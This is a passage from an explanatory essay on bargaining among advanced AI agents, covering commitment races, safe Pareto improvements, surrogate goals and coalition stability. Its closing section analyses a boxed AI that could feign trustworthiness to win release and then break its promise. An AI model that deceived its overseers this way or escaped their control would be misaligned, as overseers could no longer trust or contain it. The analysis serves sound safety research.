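Agents may also commit too early. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that judge an action only by its future consequences. Such agents make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore steer the others, so each agent wants to commit as soon as possible, perhaps before it has worked out which commitments are wise.

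Which agent commits "first" depends on whether it already knows about the other's commitment when it makes its own, not on clock time. An agent that is good at prediction might work out another's commitment long before they meet, and adjust to it. This gives skilled predictors a reason not to predict their rivals' commitments. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, originally argued that a superintelligence could resist pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" and fell back on a weaker claim, that the proposal could keep a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster. Agents that commit without predicting their rivals' commitments are also more likely to make overlapping demands.

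Kokotajlo argues that even very intelligent agents who see the danger might not wait, because each benefits individually from committing sooner, even though all would benefit if everyone waited and learned more. Devastating threats are fairly rare among people today, but people can't make themselves carry out a threat by editing their own code, and they usually have to live among others who will remember how they behaved. A few very powerful agents might have much less reason to worry about reputation. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem, and the argument depends on agents giving in to whoever committed first. An agent that refused to reward early commitments would give others no reason to race.

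Even a short delay in checking commitments can cause a clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Suppose they are equally strong, the resource is 100 units, a fight is worth 30 units to each, and each needs an hour to verify what the other has done. If one commits at noon and the other has done nothing by one o'clock, the second will see the commitment and settle for 40 units. But if the second commits at half past twelve, the demands add up to 120 units and the systems fight.

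If each system committed at a random moment within a ten-hour period, they would clash about 19% of the time. Cutting the verification delay to six minutes would reduce this to 2%, but only if the systems didn't also commit sooner. If both committed within the first six minutes, they would be certain to clash. Faster verification therefore helps only if it speeds up more than the commitments do.

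An escape clause could limit the damage, but agents might be reluctant to include one. With such a clause, each agent could demand 60 units unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. DiGiovanni points out that each might fear that the other would see the clause and demand more, and might therefore prefer a commitment without one. A waiting period before commitments become final has the same weakness, because each agent would like to be known as the one that won't withdraw.

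### Clashing ideas of fairness

Agents can also make incompatible demands without being hasty or greedy. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AGIs each modify themselves to punish bullies. One thinks that demanding more than Nash's rule allows is bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule as the limit. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war. The same two rules led A to claim 75.6 units and B to claim 30 in version 2, where B wants only 30 units.

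Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, expect this problem to arise when different developers train AI systems separately and then let them interact. They illustrate it with a game in which two players must choose the same option or get nothing. The first option gives them 4 and 1, and the second gives them 2 each. The first maximises the total, the second is best for the worse-off player, and Nash's rule selects a coin toss between the two, which gives 3 and 1.5 on average. If the game were symmetric, every impartial standard would recommend a fair coin toss, so players with different standards could still agree.

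Impartial standards rule out some demands. If two agents could receive either 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, no such standard would favour the second option. But several reasonable answers often remain, and Stastny and colleagues found that learning methods known for producing cooperation failed when these answers conflicted. Agents that could switch between standards cooperated considerably more. However, a partner that recognises only the standard that suits it can easily exploit an agent that accepts several, and an agent that guards against this will also turn away some honest partners.

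### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a way to compromise without rewarding people for holding a convenient idea of fairness. You accept a deal you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal you consider fair. Suppose you think a fair deal gives each side 12, and failure gives each side 8. Under this rule, you would refuse a deal that gives you 11 and the other side 13, but you could accept one that gives you 10 and the other side 11. You would get less than under the fair deal, but so would the other side, so it gains nothing by insisting on its view.

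Yudkowsky's post didn't mention probabilities, but a reader proposed in a comment that you could accept the deal of 11 and 13 with a probability of 80%. The other side then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, exactly what it would have got from your fair deal. In general, the probability of acceptance should be at most

p = (f − d)/(o − d)

where o is what the proposer would get from its own offer, f is what it would get from the deal you consider fair, and d is what it gets if there is no deal. Going slightly below this limit makes the unfair offer a losing choice for the proposer.

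In version 2, B thinks it is fair for A to get 70 units and B to get 30, but A offers B only 24.4 and keeps 75.6. Fighting is worth 48 units to A, so B should accept with a probability of at most (70 − 48)/(75.6 − 48), or about 0.80. At that probability, A expects 70 units, the same as it would get from the division B thinks is fair. If A demanded 80 units, the maximum probability would fall to about 0.69. These limits don't depend on when A committed to its demand, so A gains nothing by racing to commit first.

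The drawback is that B must actually refuse about one time in five, and each refusal leads to a fight that destroys 20 units. B expects about 21.9 units from following the rule, less than the 24.4 it would get by always accepting A's offer but much more than the 12 it would get by always refusing. If B makes the offer instead and A follows the same rule, A should accept 70 units with a probability of at most 0.69, so they fight almost a third of the time. These fights happen even though neither agent demands more than it considers fair.

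The rule also requires B to bind itself beforehand and let A see that it has done so, because once A has made its offer, B would do better to accept it. B must also know A's fallback. If B thinks fighting is worth only 40 to A, B will accept about 84% of the time, and A will profit from the unfair offer.

Another reply to the post avoids the fighting by giving each agent what the other considers fair for it. A would get 70 units and B would get 24.4, with 5.6 units going to waste. This is as good for A as the probabilistic rule and better for B. But A's idea of fairness would then affect only B's share, so A could threaten to adopt a harsher standard without losing anything itself, and B could do the same to A.

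### Making failure less costly

An alternative is to let the agents make whatever demands they would have made, but soften what happens when the demands clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves each at least as well off however they would have bargained without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea for players who hand a game over to representatives. Write Π(G) for the outcome the representatives would reach in game G, which the players may be unable to predict. A modified game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if

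u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G))

with certainty, for every player, where u gives the players' original utilities. The players don't need to agree on what is fair or on how likely the talks are to fail.

In their main example, two countries each decide whether to demand an oil-rich desert, and each can send its army or only its leader. An army beats an unarmed rival, so by default both countries send armies. If both demand the desert, they fight a war worth −3 to each. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, each gets 1. Both countries can do better by telling their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as the war.

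The representatives now face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make the same choices. But when both make demands, the countries actually get 1 each instead of −3. The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instructions must also depend on the other giving matching instructions, since otherwise one could send its army against an unarmed rival.

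A and B could use a simulated war in version 1. They bargain as they otherwise would, but agree that if the talks fail they will draw lots for all 100 units, with a 0.6 chance that A wins. Failure is then worth 60 to A and 40 to B on average, instead of 48 and 32, because no fight destroys anything. Suppose the talks succeed three times out of four, with a division of 58 to 42. The simulated war raises A's average from 55.5 to 58.5 units and B's from 39.5 to 41.5, as long as neither changes its demands. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a historical precedent. As with any lottery, the loser must be bound to accept the result.

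Surrogate goals, which Baumann proposed in 2017, are a different design, meant to limit the damage from threats. An agent with a surrogate goal has deliberately come to care about something it had no interest in before, so that others will threaten that instead of what it originally valued. Suppose A values rainforests and B threatens to burn some unless A hands over 5 units. A could build a successor that also hates anyone painting a certain pattern on a certain asteroid. If B then threatens to paint the pattern and the successor refuses the demand, B can carry out the threat without burning any rainforest.

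For this to work, the successor must respond to both kinds of threat in almost the same way. Suppose it gives in to either threat 70% of the time. If B burned the forest, A would lose 10 units and B would lose 1. If B painted the asteroid, A would lose nothing in terms of its original goal and B would lose 0.9. When B threatens the asteroid instead of the forest, A's average loss falls from 6.5 units to 3.5 and B's average gain rises from 3.20 to 3.23. B would go back to threatening the forest if the successor took the painting less seriously. Taking it much more seriously would invite more threats.

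### Why an agent might still refuse

The comparisons above hold demands fixed, but making failure less harmful may encourage bolder demands. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers face it when insured people take less care. In version 1, the simulated war makes failure worth 60 units to A, so A no longer has a reason to accept 58. If A now holds out every time, B gets 40 units on average. If the talks would have failed only one time in ten without the simulated war, B would have averaged 41, so B would be right to reject the simulated war.

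B would therefore want assurance that A won't raise its demands. DiGiovanni describes two possible standards. Participation independence means that A demands what it would have demanded if B had refused to take part. Foreknowledge independence means that A demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that B would refuse. A could meet the first standard without meeting the second. For example, A might expect a simulated war and demand 60 units whether or not B takes part, but it would have demanded only 50 if it had known that B would refuse. Researchers have not settled which standard agents would insist on, and either would require B to check how A would have behaved in a situation that never occurred.

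There may also be many safe Pareto improvements to choose from. A and B could replace the war in version 1 with a fair coin toss for all 100 units, which is worth 50 to each and better for both than fighting. B prefers the fair toss, but A prefers one weighted by the odds of the war. If each insists on its favourite, the war goes ahead. Oesterheld and Conitzer recognised this selection problem.

Another gap, which Oesterheld identified, is that proving new instructions better than the default instructions doesn't show they are better than every other instruction a player could give. In the desert example, one country might prefer to tell its representative to demand the desert no matter what, hoping the other country would back down.

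### What agents would choose individually

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) try to show that agents would adopt some of these improvements without first agreeing on one. As in Tennenholtz's model, each agent submits a program that can read the other's. The agents may be badly wrong about which programs they will face, so they can still clash.

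Each program contains a default way of bargaining and a procedure for renegotiating if the defaults clash. To renegotiate, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept, all at least as good for both agents as the result of the clash. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both agents. If they don't, the programs carry out their defaults. A program can adjust its set after reading the other program, so an agent can offer a modest compromise to a stubborn partner without giving up a better deal with a generous one.

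In one example, two AI assistants are trying to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. By adding the third slot to their sets, the assistants can ensure that each principal gets at least 1.

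The theorem generalises this result. Under its assumptions, each agent is at least as well off using a program that guarantees it the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, provided the other agent does the same. The pair of these payoffs is called the Pareto meet minimum, and is roughly what each agent would get by giving in completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, because some beliefs that satisfy the assumptions give agents no reason to secure anything better.

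The strength of the guarantee varies a great deal with the situation:

| Situation | Value of a fight (A, B) | Lowest efficient payoff (A, B) | Guaranteed if talks fail (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 48, 32 | 0, 0 | 48, 32 |
| Version 2 | 48, 12 | 70, 0 | 70, 12 |
| Version 1 with a doomsday weapon | −50, −50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In version 1, A and B would both rather fight than surrender everything, so the guarantee doesn't help them. In version 2, it keeps A from falling below 70 units, but B may still get only 12 while another 18 units that it wants go unused. The guarantee matters most in the last row, where a fight would also destroy things that both agents already own. It would prevent that destruction but could still leave a lot of ordinary waste.

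The proof requires agents to be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and that adding these particular compromises to their sets won't make others bargain harder. The reasoning is that the added compromises never give the other side more at the agent's own expense, so the other side has no motive to shrink its set in response. The agents must also know each other's payoffs and, when two programs seem equally good, choose the one that allows more renegotiation.

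DiGiovanni has since described two problems with the assumptions about punishment. Agents might base their demands on crude facts, such as whether a partner uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and demand more from those that do. The program in the proof also offers its compromise even to a partner that has responded by bargaining more aggressively, which could let that partner exploit it. Making the offer conditional on good behaviour looks like a simple fix, but DiGiovanni had not confirmed that it works. Until someone confirms this, the theorem is better evidence that such a guarantee is possible than that rational agents would reach it.

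### Promises that others can check afterwards

Reading another agent's program, or confirming that it has adopted a new goal, takes a lot of transparency. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can verify by watching what the agents do. The simplest is a promise not to take certain actions, which they call disarmament. It needs little technology, but deciding whether a suitable promise exists is NP-complete, so it can be very hard in large games.

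They also study token games, in which players write down their choices, reveal them together, and then act in the real dispute as they agreed beforehand. Suppose two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can claim it by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10. If each country expects to be the one that gets 5, no fixed agreement can satisfy both, because they would need 10 in total and no outcome gives them that much.

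In the token game, each payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2. A country that would have got 5 still gets 5, one that would have got 0 gets 2, and a naval clash costs each country 4 instead of 10. Each country gets at least as much as before, whichever choices the two write down. This rescaling doesn't change the structure of the game, so neither country has a reason to choose differently, which avoids the moral hazard of the simulated war.

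Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that in a two-player game, no token game of this kind can help if the original game could already end in two efficient outcomes with different payoffs. The rescaling would have to leave both outcomes unchanged, and a straight-line rule that leaves two points unchanged leaves every point unchanged. In version 1, divisions of 58 to 42 and 60 to 40 are both efficient, so A and B can't use this method. They could still replace only the failed talks, as the simulated war does, if each can credibly reveal how it would have bargained by default, but this brings back the temptation to demand more.

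Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, get around this limit by bringing in outsiders. If the talks in version 1 fail a quarter of the time, A and B could agree that after a failure they will divide the resource 48 to 32, as if they had fought, and give the remaining 20 units to an outside investor, who pays them 5 units in advance in return. Each still loses just as much when talks fail, so they have no reason to raise their demands. If they share the payment equally, A's average rises from 55.5 to 58 units and B's from 39.5 to 42, and no units go to waste.

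Such arrangements can produce a safe Pareto improvement in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary. In randomly generated games, payments between the players also made improvements much more common and larger. But the investor has to be trustworthy and needs a good estimate of how often the talks will fail, and it would also profit from making them fail. Two agents that together control nearly everything might struggle to find an outsider able to pay.

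### Early choices that rule out these remedies

DiGiovanni thinks AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe would probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone's help, but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. The main worry is that people or early AI systems will make choices that their successors can't undo. For example, a hasty promise to fight whenever a rival demands more than half may rule out a simulated war in place of a real one. DiGiovanni has found current AI models mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, so they are not reliable advisers on them.

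It may also matter whether an agent adopts a surrogate goal before or after it commits to its demands. An agent that plans to adopt the goal later knows that future threats won't harm anything it cares about now, so it may set reckless demands in the meantime. If it adopts the goal first, it will dislike the threatened outcome and so have a reason to bargain carefully. Other agents might therefore trust a surrogate goal only if the agent adopted it before committing to any particular demands.

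Sensible safety rules could also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. Developers might forbid the system to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against it pursuing the wrong goals. But if a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give that approval, the system would be unable to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests a narrow exception for cases where the system has no way to consult a human.

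## Whether agreements among three or more agents hold

When two agents bargain, each can only leave alone, so an agreement survives if both get at least what they would get at the disagreement point. Among three or more agents, some can leave together and make a separate deal. Tomasik noted that a compromise may therefore fail even if it gives every faction more than it expects from fighting alone. The theorems on conditional commitments don't remove the problem, because an equilibrium only ensures that no agent gains by deviating alone.

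### The core

Suppose A, B and C each earn nothing alone, any two of them earn 100 units together, and all three earn 120 units together. They value every unit equally and can pass units to one another freely. This is a coalitional game, which consists of a set of agents and the total v(S) that each coalition S can earn by itself. Ray and Vohra (2013) discuss the same game on a smaller scale in their survey *Coalition Formation*.

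Efficiency requires all three agents to work together. An equal split gives them 40 units each, and no agent would leave alone, since it would earn nothing. But A and B could leave together and take 50 each. C would then have nothing, so it could offer B 60 of the 100 units that B and C can earn as a pair. That would leave A with nothing, and A could offer C more than the 40 units C would keep in its deal with B.

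The core is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on for all its members by leaving. In the example, a division is in the core only if every pair already gets at least 100 units:

x_A + x_B ≥ 100, x_A + x_C ≥ 100 and x_B + x_C ≥ 100

Adding these up gives 2(x_A + x_B + x_C) ≥ 300, so the three agents need at least 150 units. They have only 120, so the core is empty. If they could earn 150 together, the core would contain only the equal split. If they could earn 180, an equal split would give each of them 60, and any pair that left would lose 20 units between them. But at 180 the core also contains unfair divisions, such as 80, 80 and 20.

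In the 1960s Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found a general test for whether a core is empty. Imagine that agents can divide their time among coalitions. Give each coalition S a weight λ_S, the share of time for which it operates, so that the weights of the coalitions containing any one agent add up to 1. The game is balanced if, for every such set of weights,

Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N)

where N is the coalition of all the agents. The Bondareva-Shapley theorem says that the core is nonempty exactly when the game is balanced. In the example, every pair could operate half the time, and together the pairs would earn 3 × ½ × 100 = 150 units. This is more than 120, so the game is not balanced.

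A fairness rule may pick a division outside the core. The Shapley value, the best-known rule for coalitional games, gives each agent the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the agents could join. In the example, an agent adds nothing if it joins first, 100 units if it joins second and 20 if it joins last, so each agent gets 40. This is the equal split that any pair can improve on. The Shapley value is certain to be in the core if the game is convex, meaning that an agent always adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. The example would be convex only if all three agents together could get at least 200 units. Tomasik doubts that real situations are always convex.

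*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) shows that Nash's rule can also pick a division outside the core even when the core is not empty. Suppose A and B can earn 100 units as a pair, and any other pair earns nothing. Nash's rule still gives each agent 40, because the only fallback it uses is what each agent would get if all the talks failed. A and B then leave, since they can earn 100 together instead of 80. They would have stayed for 50 each, with 20 for C, so the core is not empty. The Shapley value does better here, because it gives A and B about 56.7 each and C about 6.7.

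### A pie that any majority can redivide

The core can be empty however much there is to share. Yudkowsky describes a puzzle from Robin Hanson in which ten self-interested agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four outsiders a new split, with a quarter for each of the two and an eighth for each of the four. All six of these agents gain. But two of the agents with an eighth can then join the four who now have nothing and propose a sixth each, and so on without end.

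No division among the ten agents is stable, because any nine of them can vote themselves the whole pie. A stable division, meaning one in the core, would have to give every group of nine the whole pie and leave the tenth agent nothing. Any agent could be the tenth, so all ten would have to get nothing, which is impossible if they are dividing the whole pie.

Hanson used the puzzle to suggest that AIs sharing a constitution with humans could not conspire to change it, because any new pact among them would be unstable too. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on this. The argument seems weak for augmented agents, since six AIs that could bind themselves to their first pact would not need to fear that a later one would replace it.

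One reply to the puzzle is that the agents would settle on equal shares from the start. If each of the ten is equally likely to be in the winning six, each can expect a tenth of the pie on average (0.6 × 1/6). Equal division gives them the same amount without negotiation, and anyone who upset it would risk getting nothing. This is a good reason to prefer equal division to endless renegotiation, but it wouldn't stop six agents from excluding the other four if the six expected to keep their sixths. According to the same reply, an unequal arrangement might also last, with two powerful insiders keeping large shares and everyone else accepting a small one for fear of getting none.

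### Does free bargaining lead to efficiency?

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, people will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the legal rights at the start. This is now called the Coase theorem. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen challenged it with an example of two factories that pollute a laundry. Operating independently, the factories earn $3,000 and $8,000 and the laundry earns $24,000. Any two of the firms can earn $4,000 more by cooperating. If both factories close, the laundry earns $40,000, $5,000 more than the three firms' combined earnings when they operate independently.

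This game is almost the same as the one above. If we scale the gain from a pair to 100, the gain from a deal among all three is 125, still short of 150. Aivazian and Callen concluded that the firms would make and break agreements endlessly. Vind (1992) reports in *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem* that they inferred that nobody can prove the Coase theorem for games with an empty core.

*The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* accepted their arithmetic but gave two reasons to doubt the conclusion. One was that the firms could foresee where the cycle would lead. Coase calculated that if each new pair split its gain equally, and the pairs formed in a fixed order, the firms' average profits would settle at about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333. All three would do better if the laundry paid the factories to close, leaving profits of, for example, $4,750, $9,750 and $25,500. In the example with A,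 B and C, endless cycling among pairs would give each agent about 33.3 units on average, compared with 40 from an equal split among all three.

Coase's other point was that real contracts include penalties. The factories could agree to pay the laundry $10,000 each if they reopened, and the laundry could agree to pay $20,000 to any factory it excluded from a new deal. Nobody would then gain by breaking the agreement. For A, B and C, a penalty of just over 20 units would be enough, since a pair that left an equal split would gain 20.

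Coase's argument shows how the three firms could keep an efficient agreement once they had it, but not that they would reach it. He was right that all three have reason to want a contract that penalizes leaving the agreement. But two of them could first sign an exclusive contract with its own penalties, and it would then be too late for the efficient agreement.

Coase also thought that a world of costless bargaining deserved little study, since real bargaining always costs something. But these costs can make agreements either more or less stable. In the example, if setting up a breakaway pair cost 20 units, the pair would be left with 80, and an equal three-way split of 120 would be just stable. If the costs fell on the three-way deal instead, there would be less than 120 to split, and the instability would get worse. Callen and Aivazian (2003), in *The Core, Transaction Costs, and the Coase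 Theorem*, argue that costs may aggravate the problem, while Robson (2012), in *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining*, argues that they can help. Guzzini and Palestrini, in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, add a loss of reputation for agents who keep changing their agreements.

In *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem*, Aivazian, Callen and McCracken (2009) had people bargain in games with and without a core, and found that the core's existence had an important effect on how people bargained.

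### Why a pair forms first

The core shows which agreements would survive, but not which ones agents would make. *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* (Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues, 1993) addresses the second question by extending Rubinstein's model of haggling. One agent proposes a coalition and a way to divide what the coalition earns. If every proposed member accepts, the coalition forms permanently. Otherwise, the first agent to refuse makes the next proposal.

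When agents are very patient, all of them will join together immediately, whoever proposes first, only if no smaller coalition earns more per member:

v(N)/n ≥ v(S)/s for every coalition S

where n is the number of agents and s is the number in S. In the example, all three together earn 40 units each on average, but a pair earns 50, so the condition fails.

Suppose three agents can share 120 units if they all join together, while a pair can share 100. If everyone expects all three to join, each would accept about 40 units. But A could then offer 40 to B alone and keep 60, so A would leave C out. In equilibrium, whoever proposes first forms a pair, the two members split the 100 units about equally, and 20 units are lost. Including the third agent would add only 20 units, but that agent would demand about 50, because by refusing a lower offer it would get the chance to form a pair itself.

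Changing how the next proposer is chosen affects the division more than the waste. If every proposer is chosen at random, a pair still forms, but the proposer keeps about two-thirds of the 100 units. Ray and Vohra report that a pair forms in this example whenever an agent who refuses has more than a 20% chance of proposing next. *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero, 2021) also finds that choosing proposers at random tends to give the proposer a large advantage. In Montero's model, if all the agents join without delay, their expected payoffs must lie in the core.

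A nonempty core does not guarantee an efficient result. In the variant where only A and B can earn 100 as a pair, the division 50, 50 and 20 is in the core. But if A or B proposes first, A and B still form a pair without C, because C would hold out for slightly more than the 20 units it adds. If C proposes first, it includes everyone. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that an efficient equilibrium exists if the agents are patient enough and the game is strictly convex, which is a much stronger condition than having a nonempty core.

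Some bargaining procedures avoid the waste by limiting what agents can propose. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Bargaining and value* describes one that leads to the Shapley value. Ray and Vohra point out that it requires each proposal to go to everyone still in the talks, so A can't make a private offer to B. Self-interested agents would have to accept that restriction before they knew who would gain from breaking it.

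Concentrated power can also prevent waste. In another of Ray and Vohra's examples, a randomly chosen agent picks the coalition. It must share a fraction k of the earnings equally among the members, including itself, and keeps the rest. With the numbers used here, it includes everyone only if k is at most two-thirds. If it had to share nothing, it would form the efficient coalition and keep all 120 units.

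### Contracts that agents can reopen

The waste in these models depends partly on coalitions being permanent. Suppose A and B sign a binding contract that gives them 50 units each and can be changed only if both agree. They can then safely admit C, because C can no longer tempt either of them away. If the three share the extra 20 units equally, A and B get about 56.7 each and C gets about 6.7. A merger between A and B would have a similar effect, since C would then face a single agent that could earn 100 units without C.

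Ray and Vohra report that renegotiation of this kind leads to an efficient outcome in a wide class of games, though often only after a wasteful intermediate stage. One version of the result assumes that agents prefer others to do better when they lose nothing by it, which might not be true of strictly self-interested agents. Other versions instead assume that agents respond only to the current situation and not to the history of the talks.

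These results apply when a coalition's earnings don't depend on what outsiders do. Otherwise, letting agents pay one another can make the outcome less efficient. Suppose three agents get 6 each if they stay separate, while any two that form a partnership get 5 each and leave the third with nothing. Every partnership is wasteful, but two agents could form one anyway and wait for the third to pay them to dissolve it. Ray and Vohra describe a model by Armando Gomes and Philippe Jehiel in which this happens repeatedly, so the agents never settle on the efficient outcome. The problem disappears if an agent that accepts such a payment can also give up the right to form another harmful partnership.

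### One deserter or several

Preventing a single agent from leaving an agreement is a different problem from preventing a group from leaving. In the main example, an agent that abandons an equal split by itself loses all 40 of its units, but two agents that abandon it together gain. Ray and Vohra give two examples in which an agent is tempted to leave by itself. In one, three rival firms can raise their profits by jointly limiting output. In the other, three agents share the benefits of a public good, such as clean air, that each of them pays to provide.

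| | All together | One leaves, the others stay together | All separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival firms | 12 each | 16 for the leaver, 8 for each of the others | 9 each |
| Public good | 12 each | 16 for the leaver, 7 for each of the others | 6 each |

In both cases, two agents who left together would do worse than before, but one agent who left alone would gain 4 if the others stayed together. In the example with firms, the others would split up, because they would earn 9 each apart and only 8 together. The leaver would then end up with 9 instead of 12, so a firm that foresees this stays. In the public good example, the remaining two would stay together, because they would get 7 that way and only 6 if they split up. The leaver can therefore expect to keep its 16, which encourages it to leave.

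Theories of farsighted stability are meant to model agents that consider the moves that may follow their own. A coalition has a farsighted objection to an outcome if it can start a chain of moves that ends at an outcome its members prefer, and if everyone who moves later in the chain also prefers that final outcome to the one in place when they move. A set of outcomes is farsightedly stable if no farsighted objection leads from one outcome in the set to another, and if at least one leads from each outcome outside the set to an outcome inside it. Ray and Vohra warn that this definition can be too optimistic, because an agent that starts a chain may assume that the others will continue it in the way that suits that agent best.

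They also analyse the public good example as a process in which agreements last for only one period. After one agent leaves, one of the remaining two breaks up their partnership so that all three can reunite. The leaver gets 16, then 6, then 12 from then on, instead of 12 throughout. An agent therefore stays if 12 + 12δ is greater than 16 + 6δ, where δ again measures patience, so δ must be above 2/3. But if the leaver first got 19 instead of 16, even a very patient agent would leave. The three would then keep reuniting and splitting up forever, averaging about 9.7 each instead of 12.

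Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, find that preventing groups from leaving an agreement can require treating identical agents differently. In one example, three identical firms race to make a discovery. If joint research is productive enough, any two firms that left would expect more than two-thirds of the prize between them. An equal division would therefore fail, but all three can stay together if two firms get enough to make leaving unattractive.

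The same method gives A, B and C 50, 50 and 20 units, even though the core is empty. Vohra and Ray assume that a coalition that breaks away must divide its earnings by the same version of Nash's rule as everyone else. Any pair would then have to split 100 units equally, so C can't persuade B to leave, because B already has 50. They prove that this works whenever all the agents together can earn at least as much as any two separate groups combined. But self-interested agents have no reason of their own to follow the rule. C could offer B 60 units and keep 40, and both would gain. The agreement holds only if something makes agents who leave follow the rule too.

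### Faster offers, stronger contracts

Augmented agents could make offers much faster than people can, and this would speed up any cycle. It could also make desertion less attractive. Suppose A and B leave an equal split and get 50 units each per period, but only for one period, after which C breaks up their partnership. If pairs then keep forming and dissolving, and each agent is in two-thirds of them, A and B can expect about 33.3 units per period from then on. Leaving pays only if

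50(1 − δ) + 33.3δ > 40

which means that δ must be below 0.6. The faster C can respond, the shorter the period and the closer δ is to 1, so agents that react within seconds would have little to gain by leaving.

This depends on what the agents expect to happen after the first desertion. If A and B expected all three to reunite on equal terms after one period, each would gain an extra 10 units by leaving and they would lose nothing afterwards. Being able to repair agreements quickly could therefore encourage agents to break them.

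Binding contracts would stop the cycling, but they could secure a deal between two agents that excludes the third as easily as a deal among all three. Each agent risks being left out, so each has reason to sign with someone quickly, and an agent that can draft and verify a contract in seconds may not wait to see whether a three-way deal is possible.

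## When the strong may have no need to cooperate

Some augmented agents may have little reason to want an agreement. One may be so much stronger than the rest that it can take what it wants. Others may be equal in strength but have goals that leave them almost nothing to trade.

### Hume's creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak in body and mind that they were "incapable of all resistance". Hume thought common humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own no property that we had to respect. In his view, people keep the rules of justice because the rules are useful to them, and they don't need such rules with creatures that can't resist.

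The gentleness in Hume's account comes from sympathy, which a self-interested agent lacks by definition. Neither justice nor sympathy would protect Hume's creatures from such an agent. Hume also noticed how readily people believe they are in the stronger position. Hume wrote that Europeans in the Americas had been tempted to see the native peoples as such creatures, and had thrown off the restraints of both justice and humanity.

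In a third version of the example, A and B both want all 100 units, as in version 1, but A wins a fight with probability 0.99 and the fight destroys only 1 unit. Fighting is worth 0.99 × 99 = 98.01 units to A and 0.99 to B. Any deal that both prefer to fighting therefore gives B between about 1 and 2 units. Nash's rule gives B about 1.5, compared with 42 in version 1.

That division is efficient, because it wastes nothing, and stable, because B could not gain by breaking it. It is also about as unequal as a division can be. Gauthier's baseline would stop A from profiting from its strength, but A has no selfish reason to adopt it. A also has little reason to negotiate. Nash's rule gives A half a unit more than fighting, so if talking to B and checking that B keeps its word would use up more than that, A does better to attack.

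### Does better decision theory help the weak?

Under some decision theories, an agent should choose as if its choice also determined what others predict about it. Agents that follow such a theory can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma when each can accurately predict the other. Some people therefore hope that a very rational agent would share even when it has no need to cooperate, but cooperation between accurate predictors doesn't show that these agents would be generous to everyone.

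The conclusion doesn't follow. These agents cooperate because the other player's cooperation depends on theirs. If the other player will cooperate whatever they do, then under the same theory they should defect, which gets them 4 instead of 3 in the version of the game used earlier. A weak agent with nothing to offer is in an even worse position than that player, because the strong agent doesn't need its cooperation.

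Suppose B does have something to offer, because A is locked inside a computer that only B can open. Once free, A could take all 100 units. B offers to release A in return for a promise of half. Let r be the chance that B releases an A that will keep the promise, and t the chance that B releases an A that will break it. An A that will keep the promise expects 50r units and one that will break it expects 100t, so A gains by being trustworthy only if r is more than twice t. If B can't tell the two kinds apart and releases A half the time, A expects 25 units if it will keep the promise and 50 if it will break it.

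B can be much less skilled at inspecting A if it asks for less. If B wants only 1 unit, A compares 99r with 100t, so r needs to be only about 1% higher than t. But once it is free, a much more capable A can work out whether B's decision depended on what A was going to do. If B examined the wrong part of A's code, A's honesty made no difference to its release, and A gets more by keeping everything. A also benefits from looking honest to B, whether or not it is. And a B that understood A's mind well enough to rule this out could perhaps have built an agent that wanted to help it, without any bargain.

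B's friends might offer A resources to spare B. But they would have to offer more than B's resources are worth to A, and they may be able to do as much good elsewhere with less.

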